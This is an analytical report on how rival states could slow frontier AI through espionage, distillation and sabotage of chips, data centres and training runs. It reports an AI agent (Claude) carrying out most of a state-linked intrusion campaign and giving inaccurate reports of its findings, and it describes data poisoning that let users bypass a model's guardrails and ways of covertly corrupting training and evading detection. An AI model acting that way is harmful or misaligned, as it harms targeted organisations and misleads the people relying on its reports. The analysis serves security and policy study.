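# Espionage and sabotage against AI supply chains: how far rival powers can slow frontier AI

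## What can be stolen or broken, and what counts as delay

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do this work, mostly in the United States and China, and governments increasingly see it as a source of national power. A state that is behind can steal from a leading laboratory to catch up (espionage) or damage the laboratory's systems to hold it back (sabotage). Frontier AI relies on a few chip factories, on very large data centres that are impossible to hide, and on files small enough to carry out of the building on a disk. How long a delay an attack causes depends on which of these it reaches and whose progress is being measured.

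### From chip design to a working model

Every frontier model needs compute, the processing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. Compute comes from chips, and a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer to design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The finished design is a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. A spy can copy these files, but designers tailor them to one factory's manufacturing process, so they are worth much less to a country without a comparable factory.

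A semiconductor factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). A fab relies heavily on its engineers' experience, which a rival can't get from a single theft of documents.

After a processor leaves the fab, it still needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside it) and advanced packaging, which joins the parts into one unit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor dies. If some fab capacity disappeared, AI chip designers could try to outbid other buyers for what remained. They couldn't make up for lost memory or packaging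 this way, because they already use nearly all of the supply. Outbidding other buyers also wouldn't help much if an attack took out most of TSMC. Epoch AI places die production about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about 8 weeks before, so if a fab stopped, several months of chips could still be finished and shipped, as long as the later stages kept working.

The finished chips go into data centres, where a single rack of Nvidia's recent processors gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat. The Stanford review says this is too much for air cooling, so operators pump liquid through the rack. Breaking a cooling plant or substation therefore stops the chips, though it may not damage them. New data centres often wait longer for electricity than for anything else. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time it takes to get power matters more to the economics of a data centre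 than energy prices or tax breaks, and estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site over $500 million across its life.

In the data centre, researchers combine software, data and compute in a training run, which takes weeks or months and produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that weights run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorise and awkward to smuggle out over a network, but that they are easy to deploy once stolen. Research methods are easier to steal but harder to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them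 away.

The table shows what a rival could do to each input. Its entries on copying, corrupting and destroying are rough judgements. Most of its time figures come from Epoch AI's estimates of lead times for companies expanding their compute.

| Input | Copy | Corrupt | Destroy | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Yes | Yes, though testing may catch it | Only with every backup | A year or longer (IAPS) |
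| Fabs, memory and packaging plants | Slowly, through staff and tools | Yes, through insiders | Yes | 4–5 years for a new leading-edge fab; 12–18 months for delivery of key tools (Epoch AI) |
| Installed chips | No; a rival must buy or smuggle its own | Yes, before delivery | Yes | About half a year for tens of thousands (Epoch AI) |
| Data centre | Little to gain | Yes, through its control systems | Yes | 1–2 years; 2–3 for the largest (Epoch AI) |
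| Power and cooling | Little to gain | Yes, through control systems | Yes | 2–3 years for a very large power plant (Epoch AI) |
| Software and data | Yes | Yes | Only with every backup | Short, if clean copies exist |
| Researchers and their methods | Yes, by leaks or hiring | Yes, through insiders | Staff can go; published or shared ideas cannot | Years for a specialist |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Only with every copy | Short from a copy; otherwise a new training run |

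Things that are easy to copy are generally hard to destroy, and vice versa. The replacement times are for ordinary building projects, including planning, rather than repairs after an attack. Repairs could be quicker, because a damaged site may keep its grid connection and half its halls. Determined builders can also work faster than average. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical. But the replacement times also assume that suppliers are still in business, so the delay could be longer if an attack put them out of action.

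The inputs also limit one another. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, models these limits. It treats a nation's AI power as its total computing capacity, added up from server cabinets to data centres to the whole country, and maps the causal links between that total and five inputs: accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. Growth in AI makes some input scarce, which prompts investment, but new capacity arrives after a lag that differs by input. A country with plenty of chips can therefore stall for lack of electricity or water. Each nation can invest to loosen its own limits and attack to tighten its rival's. The model's structure implies, though Clancy and Naugle do not put it this way, that damage to the scarcest input slows the whole system much more than the same damage to an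 input in surplus.

Clancy and Naugle's model is so far a diagram that they have not simulated, and its growth curves are hypotheses. They leave poisoned training data and compromised chip supply chains to later versions. They also leave out improvements in training methods, which matter a good deal for delay. The model is useful for identifying where a rival might interfere, but it cannot be used to estimate how many months of delay would result.

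### Kinds of attack

Information security distinguishes confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply the scheme to AI: an attacker can steal a model, tamper with it or take its infrastructure offline. Those are the copying, corrupting and destroying of the table. Attacks also differ in how openly the attacker acts and by what route, which is closer to how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, sort them. (Their interest is deterrence: they argue that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance if rivals threaten to sabotage it, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

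- Espionage is secretly obtaining a rival's information. An intelligence service that reads a laboratory's internal messages is practising it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most companies.
- Covert sabotage degrades a system while hiding that anyone has done so. Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, is the standard example.
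- An open cyberattack disrupts a system in a way the victim cannot miss, for instance by shutting down a data centre's cooling.
- A supply-chain attack reaches the target through software, parts or services that it gets from others. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 absorbed it in training. According to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.
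- A kinetic attack uses physical force, as when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

The categories overlap, since a supply-chain attack can be used for either theft or damage. Pliny's stunt showed that such an attack was possible, but it caused no serious theft or damage.

The most important distinction for measuring delay is between theft and damage. A laboratory whose weights a rival has copied still has its weights, chips and staff, and its next training run can start on schedule. The thief has skipped a run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it catches up while the frontier, meaning the best model anyone has, stays where it was. Sabotage instead narrows the gap by slowing the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs. That may be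 right as a guide to how angry the victim will be, but the two have very different effects on the pace of AI.

This distinction isn't absolute, because theft can also slow the victim as a side effect, though it doesn't always. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that stolen research secrets speed up the thief and also help it plan better-informed sabotage. A victim may also slow its own researchers if it responds to theft by locking down its offices.

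### Outage and delay

Delay is how much later someone reaches a given milestone because of an attack. Nobody can observe when they would have reached it without the attack, so every figure for delay contains an estimate. Outage, a simpler measure, is how long the attacked facility or system is out of use.

People often quote the length of a data centre outage as if it were the delay to the owner's next model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) relays a claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could knock a $2 billion data centre offline for six months to a year. The report behind the article redacts the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Even if it is correct, the next model might be delayed by much less time than the outage lasts.

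How much less depends partly on who else is competing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratory A would reach some milestone in month 12; laboratory B, in a rival country, in month 14; and laboratory C, in the same country as A, in month 17. An attack then disables A's largest cluster for a year, while B and C carry on.

| Measure | Without the attack | With the attack | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
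| A's largest cluster | In use | Out of use | 12 months (outage) |
| Laboratory A | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| A's country (A or C, whichever is earlier) | Month 12 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| World frontier (the earliest of all) | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |

The strike caused a delay of twelve, nine, five or two months, depending on what one measures. It also turned the rival country's two-month deficit into a three-month lead, which an attacker who cares about relative position may consider a success. Someone who hoped to slow AI for the sake of safety has gained two months.

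Real clusters are large enough for the example to be worth taking seriously. Clancy and Naugle list eleven frontier data centres as they stood in early 2026, with sizes that Epoch AI estimated. The Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had the equivalent of about 472,000 Nvidia H100 processors, roughly 16 percent of the total for the eleven. Its loss would be a severe blow to one company and would leave the other 84 percent running. (The share of the world's compute would be smaller still, since the list is far from complete, and Clancy and Naugle warn that such figures date quickly.)

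A laboratory can also reassign its remaining compute after a loss. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that research and running finished models appear to account for a growing share of spending on computing infrastructure, which training once dominated. In an emergency, a laboratory could shift capacity from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into improving capabilities and 5 percent into safety. On that assumption, it could lose over 40 percent of its compute and still maintain both efforts in full if it gave up everything else.

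Growth in compute shortens the delay further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses its research while its stock of compute keeps growing. The laboratory resumes with more compute than it had, so it reaches each later milestone faster than it would have with its old stock. If compute doubles every year, the paper's equations imply that a six-month pause delays a milestone due two years after the pause began by less than two months. This result assumes a voluntary pause, in which no machines are lost. A laboratory whose data centre has burned down restarts with less compute, and if it has also lost its chip supplier, its compute may not grow at all.

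The delay can also be longer than the outage. If an intruder quietly corrupts a training run, the machines all keep running, so there is no outage, but the laboratory may have to repeat months of work. Laboratories usually protect against this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training, but these help only if the laboratory knows which ones are uncorrupted.

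The pace of AI development also depends on algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that needs half as many calculations for the same result, a laboratory with 100,000 chips can do what previously took 200,000. If a strike then destroys half of its chips, its effective compute falls only to the level before the discovery, because the method survives. A rival that steals the method doubles its own effective compute without buying more chips. Losing hardware still slows the search for the next method, because researchers need compute to run experiments.

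### What the evidence can show

Direct cases are the best evidence that an attack is possible, but there are few. The strikes of March 2026 showed that drones can reach commercial data centres and cause regional outages, but this falls far short of showing a delay to a frontier model. The record of covert attacks is probably also incomplete. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report intrusions, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. States may also have lacked a motive until now. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage models at current capability levels, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

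Accidents at chip factories and data centres provide some of the missing evidence. A fire or a power cut shows how long real equipment takes to repair, and the figures tend to be reliable because money and legal claims depend on them. Accidents probably understate the delay a capable attacker could cause, since an attacker could target the part that takes longest to replace and strike again after the repairs. They don't show whether an attack would succeed.

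Unlike accidents, older sabotage campaigns such as Stuxnet show how a determined government responds once it discovers the sabotage. The comparison with AI is imperfect because no commercial market supplies enrichment programmes with more and better centrifuges every year.

Only quantitative models estimate delay in months. Researchers can use them to compare a strike on data centres with a strike on fabs, or to project the effects of a loss over several years of growth, though no one has observed either case. The estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly compute grows, how much of what survives a government would commandeer, and how much algorithmic progress relies on hardware, and a modest change in any of these can change the estimated delay substantially.

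## Espionage: what a rival gains and what the victim loses

A rival trying to catch up with a frontier laboratory can steal its model weights, its research methods or the know-how behind its chips. The victim keeps the original, so the theft mainly affects the thief. How much the thief gains depends on what else it already has and how soon it would have made the same thing itself.

### What the thief can do the next day

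Stolen weights are useful almost at once. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that whoever copies them gets the model's abilities without the team or the months of research behind it. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. A thief with enough suitable chips could probably have the model running within days, and could retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. The thief would still lack the data and methods for building the next model. Serving the stolen model to a whole economy would also take many chips, and American export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy. The stolen model stops being useful once the thief's own models catch up with it, which at the current pace takes months rather than years.

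A stolen research method takes months to benefit the thief. Toner includes in this category a model's design, the sequence of steps for training it, practical know-how and new ideas. The thief has to write the code, test the idea on small models and wait for its next training run. The benefit then carries over to every later model, until a better method replaces the stolen one or someone publishes the same idea. Methods are especially valuable to a thief that is short of chips, because they raise its effective compute.

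Stolen chip-making know-how takes the longest to use. Chip designs are worth little without a fab advanced enough to make them, and someone who steals the manufacturing process also needs the right machines and engineers who can run them. A country without a leading-edge fab would spend years building one, and by then the best fabs would have moved on to newer processes. A chipmaker that already runs an advanced fab and is stuck on one step could benefit much sooner.

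### Insiders

The best-documented insider cases concern chips and computing systems rather than models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, in 2023 while still at Google. That November he circulated a company document with the claim that Zhisuan only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

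A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him on the trade-secret counts to one day less than a year in prison. Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding in October. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer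 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The most prominent American conviction for AI espionage is, for now, for ordinary trade-secret theft. It shows that an engineer could copy a leading company's files for a year. It is much weaker evidence that the files sped up anyone's AI, because prosecutors did not have to prove that Zhisuan built anything with them. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and Judge Chhabria went above it because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. Federal guidelines tie that range largely to the victim's proven loss, so the court probably found that Google had suffered little measurable loss.

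Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, took a marketing job with the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker. He then got trade secrets about TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process from former colleagues. He wanted to win equipment orders from TSMC, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced him to ten years in prison on charges that included breaches of the National Security Act. Three other TSMC engineers received sentences of six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to Taiwan News. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), suspended for three years. The ruling could be appealed.

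Tokyo Electron wanted to sell machines to TSMC, so it had good reason to want TSMC's production to go ahead. The case shows that details of a leading-edge process can leak through a supplier, though it doesn't show a rival catching up.

In the Netherlands, German Aksenov, a former employee of the chipmakers' supplier ASML and the chipmaker NXP, shared files on making microchips with a contact in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024. A Rotterdam court sentenced him in July 2025 to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving Russia technical assistance in breach of European Union sanctions. The court chose three years partly because it had no evidence that anyone had paid him, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). It acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks,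 according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). Russia gained documents but none of ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips and are much harder to obtain.

### Network intrusions and suppliers

Outsiders have also broken in through company networks. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal message channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the breach, which Toner counts as a theft of research methods.

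The clearest account of a state campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into other organisations. The report attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

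For theft from laboratories, what happened after the break-ins matters most. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In a typical job of this kind, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. A spy who steals files in bulk from a laboratory has to read a lot to find its methods, and AI greatly reduces that work. But the operators had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

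Anthropic did not name the victims, and its account does not list frontier weights or a rival laboratory's research among the stolen material. Anthropic made the attribution itself and could see only what the group did with Claude.

Later cases suggest that this way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that criminals and lone hackers, as well as states, now use it. It also described a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. A drone's vision system is far simpler than the software for training a frontier model, so understanding a stolen training method would probably take at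 least several days.

Thieves can get round a laboratory's defences by attacking its suppliers. In April 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, which sells training data to leading American AI companies, and took four terabytes of data. Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The data taken from Mercor was roughly the size of a leading model's weights, so file size won't always prevent the theft of weights, although laboratories presumably guard them more closely than suppliers guard their data.

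As of November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. When Toner listed known thefts for the Senate in April, she gave examples of stolen methods, hardware and data, but not weights. This is modest evidence at best that no such theft has happened, because outsiders would notice little if a state ran a stolen model only inside its own agencies.

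### Distillation through public access

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

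In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The exchanges focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide for use in training another model. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that a model trained on it could learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence through internet addresses, payment patterns and data that matched particular staff members, but it has not published the underlying logs.

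OpenAI had made a similar complaint that month, when it told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was "free-riding", according to TechInformed. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), well above the total for the February cases. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign went back to July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

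The American government has sided with the companies. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government likely knew, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the agencies also link specific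 products to specific sources, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Fable.

The newest allegation is the weakest. In October, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that no public technical records support the claim, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

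Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Its officials sounded milder at private meetings in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who regards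 the charges as an attempt by a leading company to keep others from rising the way it did.

Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training material. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. These examples weaken the claim that distilling a competitor is a peculiarly Chinese practice, but they have no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

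Whether any of this is espionage depends on what was secret. Claude's ordinary answers are for sale, and a buyer who trains on them breaks a contract. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and Toner describes the conduct in the February cases as a breach of the terms of service. She adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The case for calling it espionage is strongest when a company hides its identity to extract reasoning that the laboratory deliberately conceals. Even then it would be espionage by a company; the agencies judged that Beijing likely knew, but they did not find that it gave the orders.

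The benefit to the Chinese companies is harder to establish than the fact of the campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the American agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and says public information doesn't settle how much it contributes. Just Security says outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign. The agencies may have secret evidence, but most of the public evidence is the volume of requests, which indicates how hard the companies tried rather than how much they gained.

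Distillation on the scale of the February cases can't replace a model's basic training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 words (an assumption), the total would be 16 billion words, less than 1 percent of the several trillion that Toner says frontier models learn from. Distillation can matter a good deal in the later stages of training, where a small amount of excellent material teaches a model to reason or write code, the skills that Anthropic says the companies went after.

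Access through distillation also becomes outdated quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. A distiller needs continued access, which the laboratory can restrict, whereas a thief who has the weights can keep using them. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its newer safeguards had cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. A cut that large could in principle have shown how much Chinese progress depends on Claude, but the companies reportedly switched to OpenAI's models.

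ByteDance offers another possible comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). His choice suggests he thought distillation would save time. Comparing ByteDance with the other companies can't show how much time, because they differ in many other ways.

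### How much time theft can save

The most direct measurement of what industrial espionage is worth comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the foreign intelligence service's records of the information its informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. For each industry, they compared this flow with the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more in industries where informants sent more information.

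Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East Germany's average productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points wider at the end of the Cold War without its industrial espionage. The result held when they accounted for other ways technology could have reached the East. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, and the gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level.

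Two decades of systematic theft therefore helped East Germany but still left it well behind. Of the study's findings, the one about nearby industries applies best to AI, since the leading Chinese laboratories are close followers with the skills to use what they take. The study is less useful for estimating months of delay, because it covers a planned economy with poor access to Western equipment and because AI models go out of date far faster than 1970s industrial technology did.

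The gap between leaders and followers gives a rough limit on what a rival can gain from espionage. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated a lag of about three months for open-weight models, which anyone can download, though that comparison includes American models such as Meta's Llama. Both estimates predate Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, so the current gap may differ.

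Suppose a Chinese laboratory is always seven months behind the best American model and steals that model today. It immediately gains seven months. Three months later, its own work would have brought it within four months of the stolen model, so the advantage from the theft has shrunk to four months. After seven months the advantage is gone, unless the stolen model has helped the laboratory build something better in the meantime. A laboratory that stole every new model could stay level with the leader, but copying alone would never put it ahead.

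Theft could save a follower more time than the measured gap, because laboratories often have stronger models in-house than they have released. If a model is finished three months before its release, stealing it on the day it is finished would save the follower in this example up to ten months. The follower would save still more time if the stolen model were good enough to speed up AI research. Toner notes that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. The follower could do the same with the stolen model, as far as its chips allowed.

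The saving would probably be smaller for most thieves. A follower that is short of chips can't make full use of a stolen model, and one that can already download an open-weight model three months behind the frontier gains three months from theft, not seven. The measured gap also doesn't show how much past theft helped. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind after years of distillation, they might have been eight or fifteen months behind without it.

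A rival can also save money. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, but the American agencies argue that this leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained through distillation. If they are right, some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from money that American laboratories had already spent. The agencies have not published a corrected figure.

### Whether theft slows the leader

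The claim that theft slows the leader rests mostly on incentives. A laboratory pays for an expensive training run because it expects to sell something that competitors can't match for a while. If copying shortens that period, the run earns less, and investors may pay for fewer or smaller ones. But the laboratory could also respond by releasing its next model sooner to regain its advantage. We can't tell from theory alone which response is stronger.

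The loss of sales may also be smaller than it seems. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese copy takes no customers from it there. It would lose sales in other countries, where customers can choose a cheap Chinese model with downloadable weights. Tom's Hardware argues that this badly hurts the American companies' business model. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that anyone has cut a research budget.

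The public record shows no obvious slowdown. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, and since then OpenAI has gone from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show what OpenAI would have built without the copying. The East German study doesn't settle the question either, because it measures the gap between two economies and was not designed to detect lower investment in the West.

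Theft does cause the victim some direct harm. The agencies advise laboratories to check customers' identities more strictly, vary their models' answers and show less of the reasoning. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate users as well. These measures mainly hurt the product and sales, and affect research only indirectly. Fees from distillers who use paid accounts also offset part of the loss.

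The laboratories' ambitions are another reason to doubt that theft greatly reduces investment. Toner reports that their chief executives say they expect AI to match human experts in most fields within about two to five years, and that they then plan to go further. A company that believes this is unlikely to cancel a training run because a rival might have a copy several months sooner. Theft may still discourage some investment, but nobody has measured the effect, so an estimate of how far espionage delays the frontier should start from roughly zero.

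## Cyberattacks that corrupt or halt training

Unlike a spy, an attacker who interferes with a training run can slow the victim directly. The attacker can stop the run by shutting down the cluster, or quietly corrupt it, which can force the laboratory to discard the model. In both cases the delay depends on how soon the laboratory notices and how much training it has to repeat.

### Where an attacker can interfere

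Training repeats a short cycle a very large number of times. The cluster takes a batch of text from the training data, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradients), and adjusts the weights to lower it. Thousands of chips share the work of each cycle and exchange results throughout, so one failed machine can hold up the rest. The software periodically saves a checkpoint. After this stage, called pretraining, the laboratory usually spends a shorter period on post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools.

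An attacker could interfere at five points. The table's entries are general judgements.

| Point of entry | What interference could do | How the laboratory might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model a hidden behaviour, or lower its quality if the attacker can alter a lot of text | Filters before training and tests afterwards, though a hidden behaviour may pass both |
| Numerical computation | Produce wrong gradients, and so wrong weights | Jumps in the loss, or a different answer when another machine repeats the calculation |
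| Training code | Almost anything, from a crash to a slightly wrong update rule | Code review, or results that fall short of forecasts |
| Checkpoints | Remove the way back, or make the run restart from altered weights | A failed restart, or a mismatch with a protected copy |
| Control of the cluster | Stop the run or lock out the staff | At once |

An outsider can reach the training data by publishing text on the web. Reaching the other points of attack usually requires an insider, an intrusion or a compromised supplier.

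A laboratory notices within minutes when a training run stops. Secretly making the model worse is harder, because laboratories forecast the loss from smaller runs and test the model as it trains. They would investigate a large drop in quality, and a drop small enough that they might miss it would do little damage. For example, if an undetected alteration made every training step 5 percent less useful, a 100-day run would end about five days behind.

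### Adding up the delay

The delay to a run has three parts:

delay = time until detection + sound work lost + time to find and remove the cause

The time until detection runs from the start of the interference. Sound work lost is the training done between the last trustworthy checkpoint and the start of the interference. It excludes later training because the time until detection already includes those weeks. The formula assumes that the laboratory discards everything since the last trustworthy checkpoint and doesn't resume the run until it has removed the cause.

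Suppose an intruder shuts down a cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour. The staff notice within ten minutes, then take three days to work out how the intruder got in and rebuild the affected systems. At another laboratory, which saves checkpoints daily, a hidden fault starts four weeks into a run and goes unnoticed for six weeks. The investigation takes another two weeks. If the laboratory learns when the fault began, it can go back to the last checkpoint before that point. Otherwise it has to restart the run.

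| | Open halt | Hidden fault, start date known | Hidden fault, start date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until detection | 10 minutes | 42 days | 42 days |
| Sound work lost | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 day | 28 days |
| Time to find and remove the cause | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | About 3 days | About 57 days | 84 days |

The investigation accounts for almost all of the delay from the open halt. The laboratory could restart within hours if it accepted the risk that the intruder was still in its systems. With the hidden fault, saving checkpoints every hour would shorten the delay by less than a day. Finding the fault sooner and keeping records that show which checkpoints are clean would each help far more. A laboratory that deletes old checkpoints to save storage would have to restart training from the beginning, even if it knew exactly when the fault began.

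An open attack delays training much longer if the intruder also destroys the checkpoints. Losing every copy ten weeks into a run would add ten weeks to the three-day delay.

These figures are for a single run. The laboratory's next model might be delayed by less, because the chips can do other work during the investigation and the laboratory may be able to repair a damaged model with further training. But the laboratory's response could also waste more time than the fault itself. If the fault made each training step 5 percent less useful, the laboratory would lose about two days of progress over six weeks, but it might discard all six weeks of training if it no longer trusted the weights.

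### Accidental failures

Large training runs already stop often by accident. In a 2024 paper, Meta reported more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. The cluster still spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training, because the software restarted the run from recent checkpoints with little human help. Laboratories know how to handle crashed machines, so an attacker would have to prevent the restart to cause a serious delay.

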